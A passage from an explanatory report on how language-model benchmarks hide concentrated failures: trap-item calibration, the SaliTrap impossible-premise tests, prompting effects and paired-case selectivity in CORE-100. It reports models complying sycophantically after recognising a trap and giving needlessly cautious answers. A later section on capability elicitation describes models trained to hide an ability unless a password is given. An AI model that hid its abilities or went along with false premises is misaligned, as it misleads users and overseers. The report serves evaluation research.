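| A precondition must hold, such as a car fit to drive | 29 | 93.3% |
| **All** | **142** | **84.2%** |

Prompts that require an object to be present make up 13% of the set but account for about 31% of the wrong answers. Leaving them out would raise the average only to 87.5%, so the overall score barely reflects the weakness. These prompts were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 80.8% overall and 29.4% on this type, while GPT-5.4's was 84.0% and 60.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such gap (90.9% and 91.1%).

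GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that favoured driving in the car-wash test, scored only 31.7% on this type. The two tests use different formats, but a tester who had checked only the car-wash question would have expected a much higher score.

Eighteen prompts are a small sample, so another eighteen would give a somewhat different figure. But the pattern probably isn't an accident of these prompts, because the same type had the lowest accuracy in CORE-100, a later set of scenarios that Li and colleagues checked with human raters. Accuracy also depended on the strength of the misleading cue. Across 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three versions, it averaged 70.0% with a strong cue and 84.3% with a weak one.

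GPT-5.4 answered each of the 142 prompts ten times, and all of its errors were on 40 of them. It got all ten answers right on the other 71.8% of prompts. If it had an 84% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would have done so on only about 17%. On the 40 prompts with errors, it was wrong in an average of 5.7 answers out of ten, but it may have always failed some of these prompts and failed others only occasionally.

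Errors can also be concentrated in questions about what people believe. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested language models on 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. In one task, a user expresses a false belief and the model has to say whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes. The models scored 54.4%, compared with 80.7% when the belief belonged to someone else and 85.7% on scenarios with true statements. These figures measure the accuracy of models available in 2024 and don't show whether the errors were confident.

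### Calibration that holds only on average

Concentrated errors would do less harm if the model's confidence were lower on the cases it gets wrong. Researchers check for this by measuring calibration. A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. But calibration is also an average over items, so overconfidence on some items can cancel out underconfidence on others.

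Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of a thousand items, of which 100 are trap items.

| | Items | Stated confidence | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap items | 100 | 90% | 18 | 18% | −72 points |
| Other items | 900 | 90% | 882 | 98% | +8 points |
| **All items** | **1,000** | **90%** | **900** | **90%** | **0 points** |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is underconfident by 8 percentage points on 900 items and overconfident by 72 points on the 100 trap items. The two errors cancel in the average because 900 × 8 equals 100 × 72. A user who double-checks only answers with less than 80% confidence would check none of the 82 wrong answers to trap items.

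The usual remedies for poor calibration can't fix this because they replace each confidence level with a corrected one, such as 85% for every 90%. The model states 90% on every item, so trap items and ordinary items would get the same corrected value. To tell them apart, a correction must also use information about the question or the answer.

### Multicalibration

In *Multicalibration: Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2018), Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced a stricter requirement. Predictions are multicalibrated if they are calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. The model in the example fails this test if trap items are one of the groups.

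Real predictions never meet the requirement exactly, so researchers set a tolerance. In the version used by Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, the calibration error of a group $g$ is

$$K(g) = \sum_v \Pr[f = v \mid g]\,\big(v - \mathbb{E}[y \mid f = v,\, g]\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the confidence, $v$ runs over its possible values, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $K(g)$ is therefore the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within the group. The predictions are approximately multicalibrated if

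$$K(g) \le \frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)}$$

for every group, where $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all items and $\alpha$ is the tolerance.

For the trap items, $K$ is $0.72^2$, or about 0.52. The limit is the tolerance divided by the group's share, so with a tolerance of 0.01 and a share of 10%, it is 0.1 and the model clearly fails. But the limit is looser for smaller groups. If only 19 of the thousand items were traps, it would be about 0.53 and the same 72-point error would pass. So a tester who cares about a small group still has to check its calibration error directly.

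A common way to achieve multicalibration is to correct the confidence after the fact:

1. Collect answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.
2. Find the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the total squared error.
3. Replace the confidence there with the accuracy actually observed.
4. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

In the example, the first correction lowers the confidence on trap items from 90% to 18%. The procedure then stops because the other items are already within the tolerance. Their $K$ is $0.08^2$, or 0.0064, which is below their limit of about 0.011. Their confidence stays at 90%, although the model gets 98% of them right. The correction doesn't change the model's answers, so it still gets 82 trap items wrong, but a user would now know not to rely on its answers to trap items.

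This works only for groups that someone has thought to include. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), mainly researchers at Meta, write in *MCGrad* that companies have made little use of multicalibration partly because groups are hard to specify by hand. They also cite poor scaling to large systems and possible harm to other measures of performance.

### Measurements of subgroup calibration

Fedorova and colleagues found a real example of opposite errors that nearly cancel. They studied answers by Qwen3-8B, using a separate predictor to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Confidence here means the predictor's score, not a confidence level given in Qwen3-8B's output. They had already multicalibrated the predictor across topics.

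Among the MMLU questions in the computer-security group, answers with a score between 70% and 80% had an average score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, which is close to ideal. But the answers whose written reasoning considered more than one plausible option were right only 50.0% of the time, with an average score of 75.6%. The other 53 answers were right 90.6% of the time, with an average score of 76.4%.

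The percentages imply that the less accurate group had 34 answers, 17 of them right. A gap of 26 points between score and accuracy is about three standard errors for a group of that size, but the researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it may be more extreme than most. Their results on four benchmarks are stronger evidence. Adding groups based on the model's reasoning to the groups based on topic reduced the predictor's mean squared error on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0%, so calibration by topic had left errors that could be detected by also grouping the answers by reasoning.

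Benchmark items can also be divided by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight model families in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and other languages. Good calibration on an English benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much users can trust the same model's confidence in another language.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for badly calibrated groups without defining them in advance. On four datasets, they used computed probabilities from 12 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Their method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then picks out regions where the model is overconfident or underconfident. They measured the calibration error of these regions on questions they had not used to find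 the regions.

In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these regions were large, with an average of 41% of the test questions, but one, for a small Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, contained only 0.7%, or about eight questions.

A search for the worst region will often find something even in random data. To check this, the researchers reran the whole method on six combinations after shuffling the labels it learns from. The real gap was larger than the average shuffled gap in all six. But for Qwen3-8B on a dataset of human preferences, where the real gap was 0.135, shuffled labels still produced an average gap of 0.063. This shuffled gap is above the threshold of 0.06, so a few of the 18 could be due to chance.

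Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried two standard corrections that use only the confidence level. Both improved calibration overall, but they had inconsistent effects within the discovered regions and often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good. A correction that also used a question's position in the learned map reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions.

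## Prompts that recover the failing cases

A prompt can sometimes correct a model's wrong answers, while correcting its confidence leaves them unchanged. One of the larger tests of such prompts uses impossible tasks.

### Impossible tasks and five kinds of response

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 everyday tasks that each rest on an impossible premise. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, the user plans to study hard the day after tomorrow to raise an exam mark from the day before yesterday. The tasks contain six numbers on average, which can lead the model to calculate instead of objecting.

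A language model acted as judge and gave each response one of five labels:

- **Strict Pass**: the response points out the impossibility early, explains it and doesn't continue with the task.
- **Sycophantic Compliance**: the response points out the impossibility early but carries out the task anyway.
- **CoT Hijacked** (CoT stands for chain of thought): the response begins with the calculations and mentions the impossibility only later.
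- **Hard Fail**: the response carries out the task without any objection.
- **Refusal**: the response declines the task without showing why it is impossible.

Only a Strict Pass counts as avoiding the trap. Across 12 models, the share of tasks with a Strict Pass ranged from 8.8% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and eight models were below 30%.

Many of the failures came from models that had recognised the trap. The paper reports that GLM-5.1 still complied 86.2% of the time after recognising it, but this calculation leaves out the Strict Passes, in which the model recognised the trap and stopped. Including them lowers the figure to about 56%. The Hard Fail column in the main results probably also includes the CoT Hijacked cases, because GLM-5.1's labels add up to about 107% if the two categories are separate.

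### Asking for the knowledge without the task

A model that plans trips to carry sand in a funnel may not know that the sand will run out, or it may know this but not use it. To find out which, the researchers followed up on every Sycophantic Compliance response from four models with three new prompts. In the first, they kept the task but added a note that its premise might be impossible. In the second, they told the model that the question was a trap and asked it to explain the trap. In the third, they removed the task and asked only whether a one-sentence statement of the relevant fact was true.

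| Model | Sycophantic Compliance, share of all tasks | Strict Pass after a hint | Strict Pass after revealing the trap | Strict Pass with the task removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.1% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the misleading task suppresses it. This is probably right for the cases they retested, but nearly true by definition, because all of those responses had already mentioned the impossibility. They didn't retest the Hard Fails, where missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation. For DeepSeek-R1, which had a published Hard Fail rate of 59.7%, the retest covered 16% of the tasks and left out most of the failures.

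The version without the task is also easier than it looks. The statement the model has to judge describes the impossibility itself, for example that a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water, so a model that agrees with every statement would pass. Including some false statements would have tested for this.

### Three prompts on the full benchmark

The researchers then tried three general prompts on all 1,145 tasks with two models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None mentions funnels or exams. The first tells the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the basic real-world requirements of the task and, if they don't, to say so and stop. The second requires a one-sentence verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible" before anything else. The third warns that the question may contain a hidden premise that cannot be realised.

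| Model | Prompt | Strict Pass | Hard Fail | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| | Check the requirements | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.2% |
| | Give a verdict first | 43.8% | 0.2% | 56.0% |
| | Beware of a hidden premise | 47.8% | 5.1% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 13.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| | Check the requirements | 42.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| | Give a verdict first | 32.1% | 1.2% | 66.7% |
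| | Beware of a hidden premise | 34.7% | 12.2% | 53.1% |

The first prompt more than doubled GLM-5.1's Strict Pass rate and tripled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Hard Fails almost disappeared, yet neither model avoided the trap on more than 57.4% of tasks. This is because one sentence of objection anywhere in a response prevents a Hard Fail, while a Strict Pass requires the model to object early and then stop. For example, a response that notes that sand runs out of a funnel and then schedules 38 trips avoids a Hard Fail but does not earn a Strict Pass.

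The last column, calculated here by subtraction, shows how much of the drop in Hard Fails did not become Strict Passes. With the verdict prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Hard Fails fell by 41.8 points, but its Strict Passes rose by only 18.7. The other 23.1 points went to the labels in between. The researchers suggest that a forced verdict can become a formality that doesn't influence the rest of the answer, which would explain why the verdict prompt, the most rigid of the three, helped least.

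The first two prompts also tell the model to stop if the premise fails, which the judge rewards. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling the model what counts as a good answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since the third prompt doesn't include that instruction and still did better than the second.

The results of the two experiments are hard to reconcile. The hint in the retest turned about 498 of GLM-5.1's Sycophantic Compliance cases (98.8%) into Strict Passes. The verdict prompt also asks for a sentence on feasibility, but it produced only about 502 Strict Passes on the whole benchmark, including any tasks that GLM-5.1 had passed without help. Small differences in wording may have a large effect, the judge may have graded the two experiments differently, or the verdict prompt may have caused GLM-5.1 to fail many of the roughly 297 tasks it already handled correctly.

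Counting recoveries and regressions would test the last explanation. An appendix defines both but gives no numbers for either. Based on the totals alone, GLM-5.1's recoveries with the first prompt could be anywhere from 31% to 57% of the tasks, and its regressions from 0% to 26%.

Even without a prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Hard Fail rate differed between the main results (51.8%) and this experiment (43.0%), perhaps because the researchers counted CoT Hijacked responses differently. Its Strict Pass rate differed by only one point, so the gains in Strict Pass are much too large to be noise of this kind.

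Even these gains would be hard to see in an ordinary benchmark's average. If such tasks were 2% of the items and nothing else changed, GLM-5.1's 31.4-point gain would raise the average by about 0.6 points (0.02 × 31.4).

### What SaliTrap cannot measure

Nobody knows whether 2% is a realistic share, and SaliTrap can't be used to find out. During construction, four strong models attempted each draft task. If they saw through the trap, another model rewrote the task to hide it better, and drafts that produced failures were kept. SaliTrap itself says that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use. It also includes up to five versions of each scenario, so its 1,145 tasks may come from as few as 229 scenarios.

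This selection doesn't explain the gains from the prompts, because each prompted run is compared with an unprompted run on the same tasks, and neither GLM-5.1 nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro was in the pool. It does affect the ranking of the 12 models, since the tasks were chosen partly because the four models in the pool (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had failed them.

A more serious gap is that SaliTrap has no solvable tasks, so the right response is always to object. A prompt that made a model object to everything would score very well. The judge requires a sound explanation, which catches curt refusals. But an overly suspicious model might also find reasons why a worker can't do something feasible, such as carry sand in a bucket, and the benchmark would not reveal this. The paper reports no test of the three prompts on feasible tasks. Without such paired controls, the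 gains are only an upper limit on how much the prompts improved the models' judgement.

### Uneven gains from extended thinking

A more general way to recover failing cases is extended thinking, a mode in which many models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested it on 100 questions that should be easy for people, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

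The changes in individual categories were much larger than these 3-point gains. The table shows seven of the twelve categories for which Tang gives figures.

| Category | GPT-5.4 (points) | Claude Opus 4.6 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks that are really requests or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| The answer is stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| A broken device is needed for its own repair | +6.7 | +20.0 |
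| An object must be at the destination | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| The scope of a word such as "exactly" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Common misconceptions about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |
| Negations and exceptions | −13.3 | 0.0 |

These figures rest on very few answers. According to the text, each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 answers per model, but the results table gives totals out of 300. The category changes are all multiples of 6.7 points, or one answer in 15, so both tables are consistent with three runs per question. Claude's 33-point gain would then be five more right answers out of 15, and a change on two questions could produce it. The overall gains are ten more right answers out of 300 for GPT-5.4 and nine for Claude.

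Chance could account for part of this. If a model had a pass probability of 0.5 on every question in a category, the difference between two sets of 15 answers would have a standard error of 18 points. The real noise is probably smaller, because Claude without extended thinking got 71 of the 100 questions right every time and had 232 right answers in total, so at most 19 questions had mixed results. But if most questions are always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, the category scores depend on which five questions Tang happened to write.

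A change that appears in both models is better evidence than a large change in one. Both gained at least 20 points on indirect requests and on answers stated in the question, so extended thinking probably helps with these kinds of questions. The evidence from the losses is less convincing. Tang suggests that a model can reason its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one, but Claude did not share GPT-5.4's large drop on physics, and GPT-5.4 improved on the scope of words, where Claude got worse. On the category that includes the rental car, one model improved and the other got worse.

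### Chain of thought, then and since

Earlier research also found that reasoning helps some tasks more than others. Chain-of-thought prompting became popular because it worked well on mathematics, and many researchers assumed it would help with nearly everything. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues that covered over 100 papers and 20 datasets. They found large, consistent gains in mathematics and symbolic reasoning and little or no gain on many other tasks. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the tasks where it helped little or even hurt included questions about knowledge and common sense.

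Later work has found large differences within the remaining tasks. According to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), Liu and colleagues found tasks on which OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, did up to 36.63% worse than a counterpart that answered directly. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) tested models on images like those a robot might have to interpret. Step-by-step reasoning made the proprietary models better at drawing boxes around objects but less accurate at pointing to them.

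The effect also depends on the model. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts on seven benchmarks, including four medical ones. Adding a request for reasoning to a structured prompt raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 69.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 59.7% to 65.7% for GPT-4o. It did not help o3-mini, which reasons by default (73.2% without the request and 72.7% with it). Adding worked examples and automatically optimised instructions then changed each model's average by less than half a percentage point.

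Even on graduate-level science questions, where the request raised GPT-4o's score by 10.8 points, it lowered Claude's by 0.7. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, the best prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 81.1% to 90.7%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's only from 84.0% to 84.2%.

The largest difference was on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes. Claude scored 21.0% with the standard prompt and 35.3% with the best one, while o3-mini went from 34.0% to 34.7%. The final difference of six questions in 1,000 is too small to show which model is better, especially since each model's best result came from five prompts, though Aali and colleagues count it as a reversal in the ranking. The scores do show that the 13-point gap under the standard prompt depended on the prompt. Claude's 14.3-point gain on this benchmark raises its average over seven benchmarks by 2.0 points.

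### Flat averages in capability evaluations

The difference between a model's usual performance and its best matters most to people who test for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks with a plain prompt. With a new prompt, it solves four tasks that it had always failed and fails four that it had solved. Its score is 60% both times, so a tester who looked only at the score would miss the four newly solved tasks. Across the two prompts, the model has solved 34 different tasks, and all 34 count because someone who wants to misuse the model can choose a prompt for each task.

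*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that a success establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, but cautions that an ability shown in one context may not carry over to another. For questions about capability, the number of tasks a system solves under at least one prompt can therefore be more informative than its average score under any single prompt.

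Luck can inflate this count. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random under five prompts has a 76% chance of being right at least once. Open-ended tasks such as breaking into a test server are much harder to pass by guessing, but a tester should still rerun the new successes and check that the model didn't find a shortcut.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses in its own tests. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, fix any egregious failures they find, and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training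 compute would have.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets: two to five items for exploring the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% for the final score. This split can still miss a small group of failures. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 20 traps, a random exploratory set of five has less than a 10% chance of including a trap. A tuning set of 750 would include about 15 traps, and a prompt that raised accuracy on them by 31 percentage points would correct about five. A tester who picks the prompt with the highest average on the tuning set would instead choose one that corrects six arithmetic items.

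Sorting failures by cause reduces this risk, because twenty failures of the same kind are easier to notice as a group than as two percentage points. Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommend using a development set to separate spurious failures, which evaluators may fix or count as successes, from real bottlenecks, which they try to improve before the final test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach after testing. It reviews 6,390 test transcripts and reports refusals and faulty use of tools, which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

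More recent work on under-elicitation has focused on how much computation a model may use. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, while shorter tasks still get a full attempt. One of its simulated network attacks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that it tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of the Institute's cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. This small subgroup includes some of the tasks that matter most for estimating risk.

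Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, can also bring out an ability. *The Elicitation Game* compared it with other methods on models that the researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the user gives a password. Because the researchers knew the ability existed, they could check which methods revealed it without the password. In their summary, they report that fine-tuning worked best, while giving worked examples or writing the start of the model's reply worked only moderately well. Deliberately hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than ones that a misleading question suppresses, so prompts may do better in ordinary tests.

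## Whether a prompt improved reasoning or shifted the default answer

A model can correctly answer "drive" to the car-wash question either because it has worked out that the car must be there or because it recommends driving everywhere. If a new prompt changes the answer from "walk" to "drive", a tester can't tell from that answer whether the prompt improved the model's reasoning or only changed its default. SaliTrap has the same limitation because it has no solvable tasks.

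Reading a model's explanation doesn't settle whether a prompt improved its reasoning or shifted its default answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching app. In one condition, 6 of 20 answers recommended driving, but only 2 of those 6 mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. Another 5 answers mentioned this but did not recommend driving. The sample is small and covers a single question, and Jo counted mentions by matching text patterns, which can miss unusual wordings. A model might also use a fact without writing it down.

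A better check uses paired cases, which are two versions of an item that differ in one fact that reverses the right answer. If the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash instead of washing the car, the car can stay at home and walking 50 metres is sensible. A model that took the car into account will switch to "walk", while a model that always recommends driving will not.

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

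Li and colleagues score paired cases with two probabilities. Both refer to the cautious choice, which is the action that would satisfy the constraint (here, driving):

- $p_A$ is the chance that the model makes the cautious choice when the constraint is active.
- $p_R$ is the chance that it makes the same choice when the constraint has been removed.

The cautious choice is wrong in the second version, so the two error rates are $1-p_A$ and $p_R$. Selectivity is the difference between the two probabilities:

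$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = p_R = 1$ and a selectivity of 0, and so does a model that tosses a coin. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two versions, and it depends only on selectivity:

$$\frac{p_A + (1-p_R)}{2} = \frac{1+S}{2}$$

A benchmark that contains only constraint-present cases reports $p_A$. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives

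$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_R-(1-p_A)}{2}$$

which is half the difference between the two error rates. The model that always says "drive" would score 100% on such a benchmark, against a balanced accuracy of 50%. If a model makes more errors when the constraint is present, the formula turns negative and the benchmark understates its performance.

Balanced accuracy still doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to use an external tool. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most questions, including many that didn't need it.

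### A shifted default and a real gain

Suppose a model starts with $p_A = 0.80$ and $p_R = 0.30$. The table shows two possible effects of a prompt.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Accuracy with the constraint | Accuracy without it | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| After, shifted default | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 95% | 55% | 75% |
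| After, real gain | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A tester who scored only the constraint-present cases would see the same 15-point improvement in both rows. With the shifted default, accuracy on the other version falls by 15 points, so balanced accuracy stays at 75%. This flat average correctly shows that the model did not become more selective, but it hides that errors fell from 20% to 5% on the constraint-present version and rose from 30% to 45% on the other.

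These numbers fit a model that works out half of the cases and falls back on a default for the rest. If its default is to drive 60% of the time, then $p_A$ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 and $p_R$ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A prompt that raises the default to 90% raises $p_A$ to 0.95 and $p_R$ to 0.45, although the model still works out only half of the cases.

The average stays flat only because each version makes up half of the test. If a share $q$ of the questions has the constraint, the shifted default changes the score by $0.15q - 0.15(1-q)$, or $0.15(2q-1)$. On a benchmark made up entirely of trick questions, the score rises by 15 points. If only one in ten of a user's errands had a hidden constraint, the same prompt would lower the accuracy of the advice by 12 points.

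### CORE-100

Li and colleagues built CORE-100 to measure selectivity on closely matched pairs. Each of its 100 everyday scenarios has a choice between two actions. A single edit removes the constraint, keeps the goal and the two options the same, and changes the length by at most two words. Their earlier Heuristic Override Benchmark also includes versions without the constraint, but the researchers rewrote those more freely. In one pair, the user goes to the car wash for a friend's gift card instead of a wash before a road trip, so the goal changes too. Of 100 pairs they checked, only 4 would meet the length and similarity limits for CORE-100.

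Claude drafted the scenarios, and 22 trained annotators decided which ones to keep. Twenty of them rated the scenarios. Each version got five ratings, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario was kept if at least four of the five raters preferred the expected action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers went through 141 candidates to get 100 scenarios. They dropped one candidate because it relied on the debatable assumption that household bleach can't be used to chlorinate a pool.

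In July 2026, they collected seven answers to each version from ten models. The table gives accuracy on each version, along with the balanced accuracy and ranks calculated from it.

| Model | Correct with the constraint | Correct without it | Balanced accuracy | Rank with the constraint | Rank by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 93.8% | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 92.2% | 5 | 2 |
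| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 91.3% | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 81.6% | 90.8% | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 75.1% | 82.6% | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 81.9% | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 80.5% | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 70.5% | 10 | 10 |

Scoring only the constraint-present version overstates every model's performance, by between 4 points (DeepSeek R1) and 11 points (GPT-5.4). It also puts Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth. The top four models are within 3 points of each other on balanced accuracy, so their order is uncertain, but GPT-5.4's low selectivity is clear. Its most frequent answer was right in 92 of the 100 scenarios with the constraint. In 29 of those 92, it also made the cautious choice without the constraint, so those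 29 right answers are not evidence that it took the constraint into account.

Missed constraints are concentrated in the car-wash type, as on the Heuristic Override Benchmark. The average $p_A$ is 0.73 on that type and at least 0.92 on every other type. Unnecessary caution is spread much more evenly, with an average $p_R$ between 0.19 and 0.28 on all five types.

Each scenario has two more versions, which work like the placebo test for prompts. One states the constraint, and the other adds a clause of matching length and form that doesn't mention it. Compared with the control clause, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 more points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 more for GPT-OSS-120B. The control clause changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points, so the gains came from the content of the clause rather than the extra text.

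### Four prompts on both versions

Li and colleagues then tested four short prompts on four of the models. The first asks for step-by-step thinking, the second for a list of the conditions the goal requires, and the third for the steps or resources it requires. The fourth tells the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place is unavailable. They analysed this last prompt separately because it reveals the contrast the test measures. The table shows five of the sixteen results.

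| Model | Prompt | Change in $p_A$ | Change in $p_R$ | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | List the conditions | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 |
| DeepSeek R1 | List the steps or resources | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | List the steps or resources | −0.054 | +0.002 | −0.056 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Imagine the resource missing | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Imagine the resource missing | +0.003 | +0.073 | −0.070 |

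The researchers preregistered twelve comparisons, testing the first three prompts on each of four models. They applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and stops at the first one that is no longer significant. Only DeepSeek R1's gain from the prompt to list steps or resources remained significant (p = 0.0032 before correction and 0.038 after). The gain was 2 points of balanced accuracy, in a model that was already among the most selective. The same prompt seemed to make GPT-OSS-120B worse, but that result was not significant after correction.

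The prompt to imagine the resource missing did by far the most damage. It raised DeepSeek R1's rate of unnecessary caution from about 12% to 43%, but lowered its accuracy on the constraint-present version by only 0.3 points. A tester who ran only that version would have concluded that the prompt was harmless.

Listing the conditions looked much better on the Heuristic Override Benchmark, where the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. A more cautious default can't explain this gain, because the share rose by 10.6 points on prompts with the constraint and by 12.1 on prompts without it. Greater consistency can't fully explain it either, because mean accuracy also rose by 6.3 points. The benchmark differs from CORE-100 in how closely the pairs match, in the answer format and in the scoring, and the researchers say they can't tell which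 difference matters. The drop of 0.044 on CORE-100 is only weak evidence of harm, because it did not pass the Holm correction (p = 0.18), but the large gain did not carry over to that benchmark's closely matched pairs.

With the same prompt, Llama 4 Scout's total on the older benchmark rose by 6.6 points, although its share of correct answers on constraint-present prompts fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The researchers present this as a case where the prompt made the model worse at noticing the constraint but looked like a fix in the total. Their account leaves out the prompts without the constraint, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%, so the mean of the two shares went up by about 10 points. Under paired scoring, this looks more like an improvement combined with a less cautious default. The researchers did not test this prompt with Llama on CORE-100, which might have settled the question.

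### Grading both versions fairly

A program can read the chosen option directly from almost every CORE-100 answer. Free-form answers need a judge, and a judge can bring back the bias that the pairs are meant to expose. To test this, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose choices the program had read. Under one set of instructions, the judge was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, and it agreed with the program every time.

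The other instructions also included a description of the scenario's constraint, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", even for versions where the constraint no longer applied. The judge then marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. True accuracy on those versions was 80% (96 of 120), but accuracy calculated from the judge's marks was below 1%. The judge made no errors on the other versions, so its overall agreement with the program was still 80%.

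The judge for the Heuristic Override Benchmark had better information because its instructions specified when the constraint had been removed. Even so, two human graders agreed with it on only 87% and 75% of answers to the versions without the constraint, compared with 89% to 97% of answers to the other versions.

### How far CORE-100 can be trusted

Forced choice makes grading reliable, but it is an unusual way to give advice. A model that writes freely can ask what the trip is for, or recommend walking unless the user needs the car at the destination. Neither response counts as an answer in CORE-100, so the benchmark's error rates may not match what users see in conversation.

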